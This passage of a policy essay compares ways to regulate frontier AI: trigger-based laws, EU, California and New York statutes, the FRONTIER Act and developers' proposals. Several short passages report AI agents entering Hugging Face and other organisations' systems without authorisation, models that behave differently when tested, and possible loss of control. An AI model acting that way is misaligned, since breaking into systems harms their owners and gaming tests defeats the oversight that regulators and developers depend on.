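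In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the most powerful AI systems and to halt their development. Developers would have to show that their plans kept the risk acceptable, as makers of medical devices do. They also recommended laws that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows, so the strictest rules would not all apply at once.

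Anderljung and Bengio both later helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a way to meet a binding duty. In October 2025 Bengio went further and signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

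Winter and Bullock object that governments are bad at predicting what a new technology will need. In 1992 Congress regulated digital home taping, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. They also argue that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that authoritarian countries would keep developing it whatever democracies did. The home taping example is weaker evidence against a management-based duty to test a model and control any dangers found. The point about other countries is harder to answer, but it applies to voluntary restraint too.

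### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also enact a rule in advance that takes effect only once a specified event has happened. Karnofsky's if-then commitments work the same way, but without a statute. Legislators can choose among several kinds of triggering event.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The developer knows it in advance | It is a poor guide to what the model can do |
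| A dangerous ability shown in a test | It is closer to the danger | Testers may miss the ability |
| A serious incident | It is hard to deny | Somebody may already have been hurt |
| An official's finding that disaster is near | It can cover dangers nobody foresaw | It depends on the official's judgment and independence |

### Building the power to regulate first

Winter and Bullock call their own strategy "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

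1. Within ten years, AI might change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks such AI would have.
3. It would have military as well as civilian uses, so governments would have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Governments need years to build the ability to do this well, so they can't wait until the AI exists.

Under this test, the government would now bind companies only to light duties that keep it informed, and would impose stricter duties once it is clear that the risk is intolerable.

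Most information duties would be hard law. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a federal office. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would later check whether each company's policy was adequate and whether the company followed it. A federal law would protect whistleblowers, because California's new protection covers only employees whose work concerns catastrophic risk. Security standards for model weights would stay voluntary, though the government could make them a condition of its contracts.

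Winter and Bullock favor almost unlimited spending on the government's own expertise. They argue that with so much at stake, even a 5 percent chance of being useful would justify a measure. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart.

The proposal is much clearer about preparation than about timing. Winter and Bullock do not say how officials would know that stricter rules had become necessary, or how certain they would have to be. They also chose not to recommend wider emergency powers, because governments can abuse them. They cite the American defence department, which appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute.

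That worry is serious, but an agency that finds a danger and has no power to act must wait for Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023. If governments need to hire experts years ahead because institutions are slow, they have the same reason to pass an emergency power early, with strict limits on its use.

### Where enacted laws draw the line

The European Union has come closest to binding developers from the start. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model passes the computing threshold must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous. The provider can demonstrate compliance by following the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did. Companies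 that follow the code still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the duty to reduce risk is binding but not very precise.

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger (Brookings, *What is California’s AI safety law?*). The compliance requirement makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company chooses what to promise and may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

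New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act, which the Carnegie Endowment reported in July 2025 would bar companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. The governor negotiated changes before signing it that December. An amendment in March 2026 then brought the Act into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. California had already dropped a safety duty in 2024, when its governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047.

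Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts it among the state measures that show an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The history of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act suggests that legislators settled on disclosure partly because they could get it signed into law, so this consensus is weak evidence that disclosure is enough.

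The table compares three laws in force or about to be with the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill in Congress.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger spenders |
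| Duties to disclose | Document the model; report serious incidents | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | Much the same; report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same, plus yearly audits |
| Duties to be safe | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Follow the published framework | Follow the published framework | Meet federal minimum requirements; obey emergency orders |
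| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not enacted |

Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* estimates that New York's thresholds cover only a handful of companies. Winter and Bullock warn that such thresholds go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after its veto, DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

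They conclude that an agency should define which models count and keep the definition current. But SB 1047 would have missed DeepSeek even without its cost limit, because it also required a model to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times what DeepSeek used. The laws of California and New York use the same compute threshold. An agency would have to be free to lower that threshold as well as raise it.

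### What Congress was asked to pass

The FRONTIER Act does not seem to give its regulator that freedom. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could raise the bill's thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House in July 2026. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on its models and report critical incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would have to hire a licensed private assessor with access to their unredacted records.

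The assessor would judge whether a company had made the risk acceptable, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment involves values as much as engineering, so Hadfield and Clark's objection to leaving such judgments to private firms applies. The bill would have congressional auditors report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the industry.

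The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The boiler explosion in Brockton, which killed 58 people, would have met that threshold. The largest developers could pay for a loss of that size, so the threshold is well below the point at which liability would fail to deter them.

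Another proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents had already shown this capacity at Hugging Face, so the ban's scope depends heavily on whether meeting one criterion is enough.

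Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The next day, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

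No federal law on frontier AI safety had passed by the start of December 2026. The pending bills, and those on DNA screening, will lapse in January, when Democrats will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting her bill to override only weaker state laws, and that she might proceed without Obernolte. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. But President Trump can veto a bill, and his administration has preferred agreements like the White House accord.

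### What the developers asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought even stricter rules might become necessary. Anthropic wanted states to keep their own laws unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz, 2026).

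In October journalists learned that Anthropic had been showing legislators a draft bill. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would examine each developer and report any imminent risk to the commerce department within 72 hours. The bill's harm thresholds were close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model.

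Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Bullock, Winter's co-author, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had its own reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government had made the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

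Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. If a model passed an ability threshold, they could also hold it back until safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gave no figures. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, a clear change from the October draft.

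He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The racing models would predict this difference, because a law would make the company's American rivals wait too. The same day, OpenAI's leaders similarly asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out. They also wanted limits on how far AI could surpass people, with safeguards in place before it crossed each new threshold.

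Critics thought that slowing down would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wanted the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar repeated his call for a ban. Lifland's conclusion depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows, but if he is right, a 90-day waiting period would do little.

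### When the evidence arrives with the harm

A trigger is useful only if it operates before the harm it is meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose rules that prove unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared for the danger. Winter and Bullock likewise warn that governments that start to prepare only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

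The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is vulnerable to this objection because it covers only imminent risks. An assessor who found such a risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who would then have to make a preliminary finding. Anthropic's draft would add another step by involving a judge. This process might be quick enough for a model awaiting release, but it would have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. A suspension order also cannot retrieve model weights that people have already copied.

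Legislators can reduce this problem by attaching the trigger to the last point at which a developer can still turn back. For published weights that point comes just before publication, and for an AI system that might escape its developer's control it may come before training or internal use. Several of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered them. Amodei's proposal and the FRONTIER Act both cover internal use for this or a similar reason.

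Another remedy is to shift the burden of proof to the developer, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Claude Opus 4. A law could apply the strict duties unless the developer shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This would also help with models that recognise tests and behave differently in them, since a doubtful result would count against release. But it would cause more false alarms.

### The price of false alarms

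Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one does $100 billion of harm on average. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones, and each needless delay costs society $2 billion. Among 1,000 models, the test catches 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, which saves $900 billion, and delays about 50 safe ones, which costs $99 billion. About 85 percent of the alarms are false, but the trigger is still well worth having because it saves about nine times what it costs.

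If only 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, the test saves $90 billion and costs about $100 billion, so society would be slightly better off without it. A more accurate test or a shorter delay could reverse that result. Sensitive triggers are therefore not always worth having, but a run of false alarms is not enough to show that a particular trigger is a bad one.

People may not see it that way. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that had killed one soldier. The epidemic never came, the vaccine appears to have caused some cases of a paralysing illness, and the episode damaged public trust in vaccination. A regulator that halted several safe models might likewise lose its power before a dangerous one appeared.

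The FRONTIER Act limits the harm from a mistaken order. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. These limits also make it harder to use the power to punish a company for its politics. But an order may lapse while the danger remains if the secretary cannot prove the case again or no longer wants to.

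Legislators can also match the strictness of each duty to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal, such as a large training run, could trigger a duty to report. A worrying test result could trigger an outside assessment, and companies would have to stop work only after a more serious finding. A false alarm at the first stage then means only some paperwork for a company, so officials can tolerate many of them.

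### A reactor, a mirror bacterium and an AI model

The proposed tests give the same result for some technologies and different results for others. The table applies each test to a company that wants to run a new type of power reactor, chemists working towards a mirror bacterium, and a developer about to train its most capable AI model yet.

| Test | Reactor | Mirror bacterium | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
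| Bind now if the worst case is catastrophic | Require a licence | Ban it now | Require approval before training |
| Bind when a trigger is met | Require a licence before fuel is loaded | Ban further steps once someone makes a mirror ribosome | Depends on the trigger |
| Build the power to regulate first | Require a licence, because a regulator exists | Monitor the research, and perhaps ban the last step | Require reports and audits now, and decide on stricter rules later |

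The reactor is the easy case in a country like the United States, which has had decades to train inspectors, but the tests diverge slightly in a country building its first reactor. Someone who looks only at the worst case might be satisfied with a licensing law, while Winter and Bullock's reasoning suggests that the law will achieve little until the country has people who can judge license applications.

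For mirror bacteria, the disagreement is smaller than it appears in the table. Winter and Bullock oppose early rules mainly because they may hold back useful technology, and a ban on living mirror cells would hold back almost none. The harder question is when to restrict mirror ribosomes. A law that takes effect only once somebody has built one would let drug research continue unrestricted for longer, but fewer steps would then remain before someone could make a mirror bacterium. It would also work only if the laboratory reported that it had built the ribosome.

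The tests' results differ most for the AI model. There is no agreed way for a developer to prove that a much more capable model is safe, so requiring approval before training might amount to a ban. Lifland and Casar would accept that, but Amodei would not. A trigger based on computing power would apply as soon as the developer planned a large enough training run. A trigger based on loss of control would probably have been met in the summer of 2026, but one requiring 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would not.

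Winter and Bullock would require reports and audits and leave model approval for later. In their essay, published in April 2026 before those incidents, they accepted that strict rules could become necessary once serious risks to public safety appeared. Their test does not settle whether agents breaking into several organisations, without doing catastrophic harm, is enough to justify such rules.
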